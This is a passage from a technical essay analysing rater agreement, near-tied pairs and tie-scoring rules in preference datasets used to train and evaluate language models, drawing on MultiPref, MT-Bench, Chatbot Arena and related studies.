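| Votes of four raters, A = 73% | Every pair 84–16 | Beta curve | Coin flips and unanimous pairs |
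|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 49.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| 3–1 | 39.4% | 33.5% | 27.0% |
| 2–2 | 10.9% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

The 2–2 row is the most useful one for estimating the number of near ties. The share of unanimous pairs varies by only about three points across the table, so a count of pairs with any disagreement is nearly useless for that estimate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports roughly this kind of count for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Raters disagreed about the winner on about 39% of the pairs, once the researchers had set aside those where every answer was a tie or a slight preference. A 3–1 vote and a 2–2 vote count equally towards the 39%.

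For any agreement rate A, the 2–2 share lies between 1.5(1 − A)² and 0.75(1 − A). It is lowest when all pairs have the same margin and highest when the data are a mixture of coin flips and unanimous pairs. At 73% agreement the range is 10.9% to 20.3%, with the 84–16 dataset at the low end and the coin-flip dataset at the high end. A result clearly outside the range would mean that the raters were not independent draws from one pool.

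The test doesn't need a huge dataset. With 645 pairs, the standard error on the 2–2 share is about 1.4 points, small enough to separate the ends of the scale easily. The human evaluation released with AlpacaFarm has that many pairs with exactly four votes, according to *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, has four human judgments on each of 1,752 pairs. Its raters could answer "tie" and did so 4.9% of the time. Those answers could affect up to a fifth of the pairs, probably including many of the closest, and anyone running the test on this data would have to decide how to handle them.

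Other datasets are less suitable. HelpSteer3, a large collection of preference judgments, has about three votes per pair and was released without its high-disagreement cases. MultiPref has four votes per pair, but two come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. If all the crowdworkers preferred one response and all the experts preferred the other, the vote would be 2–2 every time, instead of the three times in eight that the formula predicts for an even split.

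Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for such reversals in MultiPref. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, and on 9.2% of these the groups picked opposite winners. These reversals may reflect a real difference in what the groups value, or they may be due to chance. They make up about 2.5% of the full dataset, and four raters choosing at random would produce a reversal one time in eight. If the raters chose at random on a fifth of MultiPref's pairs, chance alone would account for that many reversals.

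Even a perfectly measured 2–2 share leaves a wide range of possible near-tie shares. In a dataset with 73% agreement and 2–2 votes on 15.4% of pairs, the share the beta curve predicts, half the pairs could have p at about 0.67 and the other half at about 0.95, in which case none are near ties. Or 40% of the pairs could split 60–40 and the rest about 93–7. The near-tie share could be anywhere from 0 to 40% given these four-rater votes, compared with 0 to 56% given only two-rater agreement. The 2–2 share would have to exceed 19.4%, almost the top of its range, to prove that any near ties exist.

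### How much can a few votes per pair recover?

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies a general version of this problem. Each of many coins has its own unknown chance of landing heads and is tossed a small number of times, t. The aim is to estimate the distribution of those chances without necessarily learning each coin's chance. In a preference dataset, each pair is a coin and each vote is a toss.

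Pooling the results from all the coins works better than the simplest method, which is to estimate each coin's chance of heads from its own tosses and plot the estimates. With two tosses per coin, every estimate is 0, one half or 1, so the plot is badly wrong. In one example, each coin is tossed twice, and the four possible outcomes (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order) are equally common. Half the coins land the same way twice, so agreement is 50%, and at that rate A alone is enough to show that nearly all the coins are fair.

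Tian and colleagues show that t tosses per coin reveal the first t moments of the spread, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Their method estimates these averages and then searches for a spread that matches them. The tosses give no further information about the spread, because any two spreads with the same first t moments give every outcome the same probability.

The third rater added no new information because which response counts as "first" is arbitrary. The spread of p can therefore be treated as symmetric around one half, and in a symmetric spread the odd moments carry no extra information. The second, fourth and sixth raters each add new information, while a fifth only makes the existing averages more precise.

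Tian and colleagues measure error as the average distance the estimated values of p would have to move to match the true ones. With t flips per coin, any method has an error of more than 1/(4t) on some spreads, however many coins there are. For four votes per pair that is about 0.06, which is large compared with a near-tie band that extends only 0.1 on either side of one half. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take more than 25 votes on every pair. These are worst cases, and other spreads may be easier to recover.

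Better statistical methods can't remove this limit. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) analyzed the method of choosing the spread that makes the observed votes most probable. They found that it has the same limit when votes are few, and they point out that many different spreads can fit the same votes equally well. They trace the problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to know how ability varied across a population when each person had answered only a few test questions.

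### The majority of three raters

Stiennon and colleagues also reported agreement on the part of their training data with enough shared comparisons. A single hired rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority answer of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Three raters and a researcher make four votes, so this result gives the same kind of information about the spread as the 2–2 share.

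Assume for now that the researcher is just another draw from the same pool. The majority of three picks the first response with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1/2 + d, that works out at 1/2 + 3d/2 − 2d³. Combining it with the researcher's own probability, and averaging over pairs, gives:

agreement with the majority = 1/2 + 3 × (mean of d²) − 4 × (mean of d⁴)

Agreement of 72% with a single rater means that the mean of d² is 0.11. If all pairs are alike, the mean of d⁴ is 0.0121 and the majority of three raters should match the researcher 78% of the time. If every pair is either a coin flip or a certainty, the mean of d⁴ is 0.0275 and the prediction stays at 72%, because three votes are no better than one when raters are unanimous or choose at random. The beta curve predicts 75%.

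The observed 77% is nearer to the prediction for identical pairs. Taken at face value, it would limit near ties to 22% of the pairs, whereas the 72% alone allows up to 58%. But Stiennon and colleagues give no error for either figure, and the errors they give for similar figures are between 2 and 4 points. If the true figure were 75% rather than 77%, the limit on near ties would rise to 44%. The errors on the 72% and the 77% may partly cancel, because both describe agreement with the same researchers, but we can't tell by how much from the published numbers.

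The assumption that raters and researchers form a single pool is also doubtful, because the researchers wrote the instructions and the raters followed them. Suppose the hired raters favor one response in a pair by a margin ℓ, and the researchers favor the same response by r. Taking the raters' majority vote then raises their agreement with the researchers on that pair by ℓr(1 − 4ℓ²). This increase is zero when the raters are evenly split (ℓ = 0) or unanimous (ℓ = 1/2), whatever the value of r. So if the rise from 72% to 77% is real, some pairs must have divided the hired raters unevenly, and the pairs cannot all be coin flips or certainties.

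The prediction of 78% for identical pairs is less secure. If the researchers had all agreed on every pair and the hired raters had split 72–28 in favor of the researchers' choice, the majority of hired raters would have matched that choice 81% of the time. But on one set of summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points.

The formula also helps in reading other reports, because developers sometimes give agreement with a majority where a reader might expect agreement between two people. In AlpacaFarm, a person matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. Two individuals would then agree about 62% of the time if every pair divided raters in the same proportion, and 66% of the time if raters were either evenly split or unanimous on each pair.

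## Do close pairs account for the disagreement that is observed?

Raters agree less when two responses come from closely matched sources, but much of the disagreement in published data seems to have other causes. The votes on a pair can't show by themselves whether closeness causes disagreement, because agreement is calculated from p and is low by definition when p is near one half. We also need separate evidence that the two responses are close, such as knowing that one model wrote both, and a way to tell raters who find the responses equally good from raters who firmly prefer opposite ones.

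### Responses from the same source

Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other less often when the summaries they compared were more alike. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where one summary was written by a human and the other by a baseline model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The hired raters' agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, but that range reflects differences in the raters' skill as well as in the difficulty of the pairs, so the researchers' own figures show the effect of difficulty more clearly.

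Agreement can fall from 80% to 65% on harder pairs even if most of those pairs aren't near ties. If quality gaps follow a normal curve, near ties rise from about 10% of pairs to about 22%. The rest of the fall comes from pairs that are only moderately close.

The researchers also discussed some comparisons with one another and agreed on those about 95% of the time. In a discussion, one researcher might point out that a summary contains a claim missing from the post. If nothing had favored either summary, they would have had little to tell each other, so many of the original disagreements were probably not over true ties.

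Discussion can also produce agreement when neither response is better. The team's instructions list six qualities of a good summary, from essence and clarity down to style. The qualities near the top get more weight, but there are no firm rules for trading one off against another. Two researchers who weigh accuracy and brevity differently could agree on a weighting, or one could give way. A new group of raters might still split evenly over the same pair. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that people can resolve many splits, but weaker evidence that one summary was better all along.

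Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried something similar with an AI judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Presumably, then, in about four cases in ten they accepted GPT-4's choice as reasonable but kept their own.

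The same team built some very close pairs by asking GPT-3.5 each question twice, and even people could not always tell the two answers apart. Because the answers were so similar, the order in which they appeared decided many of the verdicts. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 65% of these pairs after the team swapped the order, and on another 30% it favored whichever answer came first. An early version of Claude gave the same verdict on only 24%.

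Exact ties occur in practice too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked many models to write a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The team also had single models answer each open-ended question 50 times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A developer who draws both responses from one model can therefore expect many close pairs, although two similar answers can still differ in quality if one contains a mistake.

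### Closely matched models

Another test is whether raters disagree more when the two *models* are closely matched. For their benchmark MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 questions. Some 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The team calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with people for each pair of models, excluding ties. Agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between the models' win rates widened.

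Part of that rise follows from arithmetic. If people and GPT-4 each choose one model's answers 95% of the time, they must agree at least 90% of the time, whatever the questions. The 70% agreement for the most closely matched models is more informative. A judge agrees with randomly drawn raters most often by always choosing the answer that most of them prefer, so GPT-4 could reach 70% only if, on average, at least 70% of people favored the same answer. That is well outside the 60–40 band for near ties. The 70% is a rough figure, based on about 200 votes per pairing of models, but people clearly weren't evenly split on every question.

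The general formula shows why. Count one model's response as the first in every pair. Let w be its share of the votes against the other model, and let V be the variance of p from prompt to prompt. The mean of d² is then (w − 1/2)² + V, so:

A = 1/2 + 2(w − 1/2)² + 2V

When two models win equally often, w is one half and the middle term is zero. All agreement above 50% then comes from V, the extent to which each model wins clearly on some prompts and loses clearly on others. V can still be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, so agreement can be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

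Lee counted the comparisons within 0.10 of an even win rate for images and code as well as for Arena's chat answers.

| Material | Within 0.10 of even | What each win rate covers | Fewest votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers (Arena) | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | Two models, many prompts | 200 |
| Images (Pick-a-Pic) | 710 of 5,016 (14.2%) | Two models, one prompt | 10 |
| Code (BigCodeArena) | 27 of 66 (41%) | Two models, many tasks | 10 |

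The code figure is the highest even though raters could run the programs and see whether they worked. Lee infers that code is still hard to judge because people also care about things like readability and design. That may be right, but two models would also be evenly matched overall if each wrote working programs for a different half of the tasks.

Of the three figures, the image figure is the closest to a count of near-tied pairs, because only it describes single prompts. The count is noisy, though. With ten votes, a 70–30 comparison lands within 0.10 of even about a third of the time, and a true 50–50 comparison lands outside that range just as often. Lee also discarded the votes of people who saw no difference between the images, which probably removed some of the closest comparisons.

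Nobody can make such a count for Arena. More than 99.9% of the prompts Lee examined there had only one vote for a given pair of models, so p for any single pair of responses is unknown. Lee divides the variation in Arena's votes into a part between prompts and a part within them, and reports 0.000 for the part within prompts. That zero follows from having one vote per prompt, and doesn't mean that people would have agreed if several had judged the same responses.

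### A dataset where the gap between models made no difference

MultiPref seems to contradict the MT-Bench result. Jha sorted MultiPref's 10,461 pairs into thirds by how far apart the two models were in quality, and checked how often the experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers'. The labels differed on 48.1% of pairs for the most closely matched models, 50.3% for the middle third and 51.4% for the most widely separated. If close models were the main source of disagreement, the rate should have fallen as the quality gap widened. Differences between experts and crowdworkers don't explain the disagreement either, since the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Raters could answer "tie", so some of these disagreements are between a tie and a winner.

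The test was not a strong one, because the six models' win rates spanned only about 20 points from best to worst. If one model wins 65% of the votes against another, the middle term of the formula adds only 4.5 points to agreement. Even if every disagreement came from closeness between responses, sorting by model would have changed agreement by only a few points. MT-Bench had a much wider range of models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant.

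The labels add more noise. Each group had two raters per pair, and when they split, a tie-breaking rule decided the group's "majority" label. Jha tried four such rules on the full dataset, and the share of pairs on which the groups differed ranged from 36.6% to 49.8%. The experts split on half the pairs, so the tie-breaking rule could easily hide a difference of a few points.

Still, the figure rose by three points where closeness should have made it fall, so the result is some evidence against closeness as the main explanation for disagreement in MultiPref. In general, comparing models of unequal strength can show whether raters agree more when one model is much stronger, but not how many disputed pairs between evenly matched models were close.

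### Indifference, taste and error

A pair can split evenly because raters are indifferent, because they have opposed tastes, or because some of them make mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue for distinguishing these causes. They use "human label variation" for legitimate differences between people, such as whether they want a list of blue cocktail recipes with or without a friendly introduction. They count a tie as legitimate indifference, and raters who all answer "tie" as agreeing. Errors are labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. The distinction is sound, but forced-choice labels don't show which of these causes produced a split.

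*Diverging Preferences* offers the most detailed evidence on the causes of disagreement. Its researchers read disputed pairs from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response for helpfulness. They identified ten causes in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
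| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

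The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from raters' mistakes. The table can't fully support this, because it classifies differences between responses, not raters' reasons for choosing. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Some raters may have strong views about that difference, while others may notice it, not care, and pick one. Indifference isn't among the ten causes, and the researchers had already removed pairs on which every rating was a tie or a slight preference. The "errors" row has a similar problem, since it records faults in the responses but not whether one rater missed a fault or both saw it and disagreed about how much it mattered.

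Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of opposed tastes. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs, at least one rater found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better. The figure for HelpSteer2 is 15%. Disputed pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, so strong opposition occurs in a little over a quarter of the disputes in MultiPref and more than 60% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure may be inflated because its raters scored each response separately and the researchers counted any difference of two points or more as a strong preference.

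The same paper also used models to check whether disputed pairs look like ties. A language model that judged MultiPref pairs, and could call a tie, named a winner on 74% of disputed pairs. It did so on 73% of the pairs where people agreed on a winner and 43% of the pairs that most people called a tie. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 gave a similar though weaker result. The average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.22 when people disagreed, 1.57 when they agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie.

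The models treated disputed pairs more like clear wins than ties, which suggests that most of these pairs weren't close and that the responses usually differed noticeably. This doesn't prove that the raters had firm preferences, because a model that always favors longer answers would also confidently predict a winner where people are indifferent.

Raters' use of ties suggests that indifference matters more in some other datasets. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate course judged 720 pairs of AI responses, with two people judging each pair. They could pick either response or neither. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one person had a preference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people gave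 the same answer on 44% of comparisons and picked opposite winners on 10%. Opposite winners account for nearly half of the disagreements in the first study and under a fifth in the second.

More raters per pair would give a better estimate of p, but would not show why raters split. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 votes on each of their pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Disagreement was often high and varied widely from pair to pair, and they attribute much of it to personal preferences between answers of comparable overall quality. But two answers can get equal average ratings either because raters are indifferent between them or because raters have opposed tastes. Asking the same 25 people again would help distinguish these explanations, while asking another 25 would not.

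### Asking the same rater twice

Raters match themselves at least as often as they match each other, and the size of the difference can be worked out. If rater i picks the first response with probability pᵢ and answers afresh each time, she repeats her earlier answer with probability 1/2 + 2(pᵢ − 1/2)². Across raters, the average of (pᵢ − 1/2)² is d² plus the variance of pᵢ, so:

self-agreement = 1/2 + 2d² + 2 × (variance of pᵢ across raters)

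Agreement between different raters is 1/2 + 2d². Subtracting it leaves:

self-agreement − agreement = 2 × (variance of pᵢ across raters)

The result for an evenly split pair depends on what kind of raters produced the split.

| Raters of an evenly split pair | Variance of pᵢ | Agreement with others | Agreement with self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Half lean 80–20 one way, half the other | 0.09 | 50% | 68% |
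| Half firmly prefer each response | 0.25 | 50% | 100% |

The same subtraction, averaged over a whole dataset, divides disagreement into two parts. If raters agree with each other 73% of the time and with themselves 85% of the time, 15 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement come from raters being inconsistent with themselves and 12 from stable differences between raters.

Careless mistakes count as wavering. If everyone prefers the same summary but each person clicks the wrong one 10% of the time, agreement and self-agreement are both 82%. Lopsided votes on the pair distinguish these mistakes from indifference.

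Consistent mistakes are harder to catch. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers each time, so retesting her won't reveal how she reads the word. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. Explanations help, but Xu and colleagues report that researchers still can't reliably separate error from legitimate variation.

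The test also assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers her first answer, she will probably repeat it, which makes her judgments look more stable than they are. A habit of picking the response on the left has the same effect if the order stays the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) guards against both problems. Its raters judged how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and their ratings were highly stable. However, people's judgments of similarity may be more stable than their preferences.

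For preferences, the closest thing to a pure repeat test is the three-day experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people chose the same answer again 68% of the time. The formula gives the same figure if everyone has an 80% chance of choosing one answer and a 20% chance of choosing the other on every pair. The researchers had screened 100 candidate pairs for each person and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences, so people evidently can waver even between plainly different answers. But each participant judged answers to her own questions. Since no two people saw the same pair, the experiment can't show how much stable differences in taste add to disagreement.

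Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how often people agreed with themselves and with each other on the same material, using two formats. Each person compared two responses directly and, at a different time, scored each one separately from 1 to 5. A person's direct choice matched the one implied by their scores 60% of the time. Two different people's direct choices matched 59% of the time, and their implied choices matched 54% of the time. Taken at face value, the small difference between self-agreement and agreement with others means that nearly all the disagreement came from people wavering in their own judgments.

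That reading is too strong, because the change of format could itself have changed people's answers and lowered self-agreement. The same person also named opposite winners in the two formats on only 12% of pairs, while two people making direct choices did so on 19%, so stable differences in taste could explain some of the disagreement between people.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the items that caused strong disagreement in the two formats, and concluded that the format matters more than the material. The low overlap is weak evidence for this, because each item had only two raters. Two people judging an exact tie under forced choice agree half the time, so a pair that is tied in both formats will often look disputed in only one.

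Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The team then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was exactly the same. They judged that 25 were "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion, 14 were preferences formed on the spot, four were confusion about the task, and one was a real but unsettled view. These proportions depend heavily on the team's definitions. They treated a case as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for a greeting fell into that category almost automatically. The 44 cases also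 can't be used to estimate how often people waver, because the team selected them for being inconsistent.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that raters' inconsistency doesn't always cancel out. People rated how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent raters do lean one way, their votes on a pair can produce a clear majority that doesn't reflect a firm preference.

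None of these studies measured both self-agreement and agreement between raters on the same pairs in the same format. Doing so would take little extra labeling, since about 400 repeated judgments are enough to estimate a self-agreement rate of 80% with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues could have done this by showing raters some questions from their shared pool again a few weeks later, with the summaries in a new random order.

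## What happens to agreement when raters may answer "tie"?

Many interfaces let raters answer "tie" instead of picking a winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) includes a pair for which "tie" seems the right answer. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Ten reward models, trained on the Anthropic dataset that contains this pair, gave the two responses almost the same score on average.

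Allowing raters to answer "tie" lowers agreement on most near-tied pairs, even though it lets two raters who find the responses equally good both say so.

### Three answers instead of two

Suppose a randomly drawn rater picks the first response with probability a, picks the second with probability b, and answers "tie" with probability t. If "tie" counts as an answer like any other, two raters match when they give the same one of the three answers:

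three-way agreement = a² + b² + t²

On a balanced pair, where both responses are equally popular, a and b are each (1 − t)/2, and the formula becomes:

three-way agreement on a balanced pair = (3t² − 2t + 1)/2

| Chance of answering "tie" (t) | Three-way agreement on a balanced pair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 41.5% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 66.7% | 50% |
| 80% | 66% |
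| 100% | 100% |

Agreement falls to a minimum of one third when the three answers are equally common, and returns to 50% only when two thirds of raters answer "tie". If fewer raters do, the option lowers agreement on the near-tied pairs it was meant for, because each "tie" doesn't match the answers of raters who picked a winner.

The same threshold applies to lopsided pairs, provided that raters who would answer "tie" toss a coin when the button is missing. A coin toss matches any other answer half the time. The chance that at least one of two raters is a would-be "tie" is 2t − t², so under forced choice these cases add t − t²/2 to agreement. With a tie button they add only t², the chance that both raters press it. The difference is:

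change in agreement from adding a tie option = 3t²/2 − t

The change is negative whenever t is between zero and two thirds, whatever a and b are. The largest possible loss is 16.7 percentage points, at t = 1/3.

### One dataset, five scores

Instead of three-way scoring, some researchers drop every case in which either rater answered "tie" and measure agreement on the rest, which is called *decisive-only agreement*. Others give half credit when one rater answers "tie" and the other picks a winner. The most lenient rule counts a "tie" as agreeing with any answer, so raters disagree only when they pick opposite winners.

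In a hypothetical dataset, half the pairs are clear and half are balanced. On the clear pairs, 95% of raters prefer one response, 5% prefer the other and nobody answers "tie". On the balanced pairs, half the raters answer "tie" and a quarter prefer each response.

| Scoring rule | Clear pairs | Balanced pairs | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, no tie option | 90.5% | 50% | 70% |
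| Three-way | 90.5% | 37.5% | 64% |
| Half credit for "tie" against a winner | 90.5% | 62.5% | 76.5% |
| Decisive-only | 90.5% | 50% | 82% |
| "Tie" agrees with anything | 90.5% | 87.5% | 89% |

The raters and the pairs are the same in every row, yet agreement runs from 64% to 89%.

Decisive-only agreement equals forced-choice agreement on each kind of pair, but it is 12 points higher for the whole dataset, entirely because it weights the pairs differently. Two raters always both pick a winner on a clear pair, but do so only a quarter of the time on a balanced one, so clear pairs make up 80% of the cases that remain after ties are excluded, instead of 50%. In general, decisive-only scoring weights each pair by (1 − t)², the chance that both raters pick a winner, and so measures agreement on an easier set of pairs. With many votes per pair, a developer could correct for this by calculating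 the decisive-only rate for each pair and then averaging the pairs equally, which gives 70% again in this example.

Half-credit scoring comes closer to forced choice. When one rater answers "tie" and the other picks a winner, the comparison scores one half, which is what it would score on average if the first rater tossed a coin. The two rules differ only when both raters answer "tie", which happens with probability t². Half-credit scoring counts that as a full match, while two coin tosses would match half the time, so half-credit agreement is higher by t²/2.

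The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a comparison between datasets. Under three-way scoring, agreement is 59% in Dsouza and Kovatchev's course experiment and 44% in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the study of AI-generated research ideas. Half credit narrows the gap to 70% against 67%. If a "tie" counts as agreeing with any answer, the research-ideas study is ahead, at 90% against 81%.

The scoring rule also matters to raters if a developer screens them on agreement. When a rater sees no difference between the responses in a balanced pair, "tie" is her best answer under three-way scoring only if more than a third of the other raters would give it. Under half credit, she never does worse by answering "tie". Under decisive-only scoring, she can exclude any hard pair from her score by calling it a tie. Under the most lenient rule, she can get perfect agreement by answering "tie" on every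 pair.

### MT-Bench with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues reported how often the people who judged MT-Bench agreed with each other, both with ties counted and with ties excluded. Each question in that benchmark has a follow-up, and people judged the two turns separately. They agreed 63% of the time with ties and 81% without on the first turn, and 67% and 82% on the second. The paper mainly compares GPT-4's 85% agreement with people to the 81% figure, which excludes ties.

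The published counts are enough to work out what happened to the ties. The 63% rests on 721 "votes" and the 81% on 479. These are almost certainly *vote pairs*, meaning two people's votes on the same pair of answers. The paper defines human agreement this way, and its other counts fit. People cast 1,343 first-turn votes on 821 answer pairs. The comparison of individuals with the majority used 892 of those votes, presumably because it left out answer pairs with a single vote. That would leave 370 answer pairs. If the 892 votes are spread across them as evenly as possible, they form 674 vote pairs, and a few dozen answer pairs with four votes would bring the total to 721. The same reasoning gives at least 662 vote pairs for the second turn, where the published count is 707.

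On the first turn, two people gave the same answer in 63% of 721 vote pairs, or about 454. In the 479 pairs where neither answered "tie", they picked the same winner 81% of the time, or in about 388 pairs. The remaining 66 matches must be pairs where both answered "tie", which is 27% of the 242 pairs with at least one "tie". On the second turn, both answered "tie" in 85 of 233 such pairs, or 36%.

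These percentages are lower than the chance that a second person matches a given "tie", because a double tie is one vote pair but contains two matching "tie" answers. On the first turn, the 66 double ties account for 132 of the 308 "tie" answers, so when one person answered "tie", the other did too about 43% of the time. On the second turn, the figure was about 53%. Rounding in the published percentages could move either estimate by about three points.

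People answered "tie" about 21% of the time on the first turn. If they had spread their ties evenly over the pairs, a second person would have agreed with a "tie" only 21% of the time. The observed rate is twice that, so people did share some sense of which pairs were close. Still, when one person answered "tie" on the first turn, the other picked a winner more than half the time.

The same counts give agreement under the other rules. The forced-choice row assumes that every "tie" would have become a coin toss.

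| Scoring rule | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way (published) | 63% | 67% |
| Forced choice (estimated) | 71% | 71% |
| Half credit | 75% | 77% |
| Decisive-only (published) | 81% | 82% |
| "Tie" agrees with anything | 87% | 88% |

The four-point rise in three-way agreement from the first turn to the second almost disappears under forced choice. It came mainly from people matching each other's ties more often, not from agreeing more about winners.

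Using the wrong row would distort an estimate of how many pairs are near ties. Under the limit derived earlier, at most 40% of pairs can be near ties if agreement is 81%, and about 60% if it is 71%. The 40% limit applies only to cases where both people picked a winner, which excludes a third of the vote pairs, probably including many of the closest.

The voting page also affected these numbers by asking people to use the tie button "sparsely" and letting them skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. Without that request and the skip option, people would probably have answered "tie" more often. That could have raised or lowered three-way agreement, depending on whether they chose "tie" for the same pairs.

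### Where ties fall

On Arena, voters answer "tie" more often when the two models are evenly matched. The median tie rate was 11.4% in the matchups Lee studied, and a tenth of them had a rate above 22.9%. The median was 21.1% in matchups where the models' shares of the decisive votes were within 0.10 of even. Across all the matchups, the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575.

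This is consistent with people using the tie button for close pairs, although only six matchups fell in the closest group. The tie rate is also a poor measure of how many pairs are near ties, because voters named a winner about four times in five even between evenly matched models. Some of them saw a clear difference on that prompt, and others probably picked a winner from two responses that would have split a larger group evenly.

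Leaving out ties makes matchups look less close than they are. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side multiplies the winning margin by 1 − t, where t is the tie rate. When Lee counted ties this way, the cutoff for the closest tenth of matchups fell from a margin of 0.133 to 0.105. This 21% drop is about what a 21% tie rate should produce.

Other counts of Arena ties are much higher. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models with tied comparisons, reports that 29.4% of votes in an earlier Arena dataset were ties. Lee's figure is a median over frequently compared models, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that Arena has a separate button for two bad answers, and researchers don't all treat those votes the same way. On Search Arena, a related site where people compare AI systems that search the web, voters called 20.5% of single-question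 contests a tie and said that both answers were bad in another 11.4%, according to *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025). The tie rate there is about 20% or about 32%, depending on whether "both bad" votes count as ties.

A "both bad" vote is weak evidence of a near tie. A rater who rejects both answers may still find one much worse, and would readily pick the other if forced to choose.

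### Raters with different thresholds

Some people need to see a larger difference than others before they name a winner. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. The experts could choose either painting or a tie. At least one expert never answered "tie", and another did so on 25.7% of comparisons.

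A difference in how often experts answer "tie" lowers their agreement even if they see exactly the same thing. If one rater never answers "tie" and another does so on 25.7% of the same pairs, they must disagree on at least that share, so their three-way agreement can't exceed 74.3%. In the extreme case, one rater always answers "tie" when two paintings seem equally good and the other always picks one, so they never agree on pairs that both find equally good.

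The experts who used more ties also agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real distinctions in quality. They may be right, but with 15 experts it is hard to rule out other explanations. For example, experts who found the task harder may have both answered "tie" more often and ranked the paintings less reliably.

The painting study also measured how often experts repeated their own answers in the same format. Each expert saw 30 comparisons twice, with at least ten others in between, and gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of comparisons, and at least four agreed on 65.6%. These two figures imply that two different experts agreed, on average, on between 63% and 70% of comparisons. Even the least consistent expert's rate of repeating her own answers was higher than this, which suggests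 stable differences between experts, possibly in how they used ties as well as in taste. Experts may also have remembered their earlier answers, since ten comparisons took only a few minutes.

AI judges also have a threshold for calling a tie, and the prompt can shift it. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the Search Arena contests and told it to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. It called ties in only 4.25% of contests, while voters did in about 32%, counting "both bad" as a tie. That difference alone keeps three-way agreement below 73%. GPT-4.1 picked the voter's winner 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times, so decisive-only agreement was 68%. Three-way agreement over all 5,103 contests was at most 49%.

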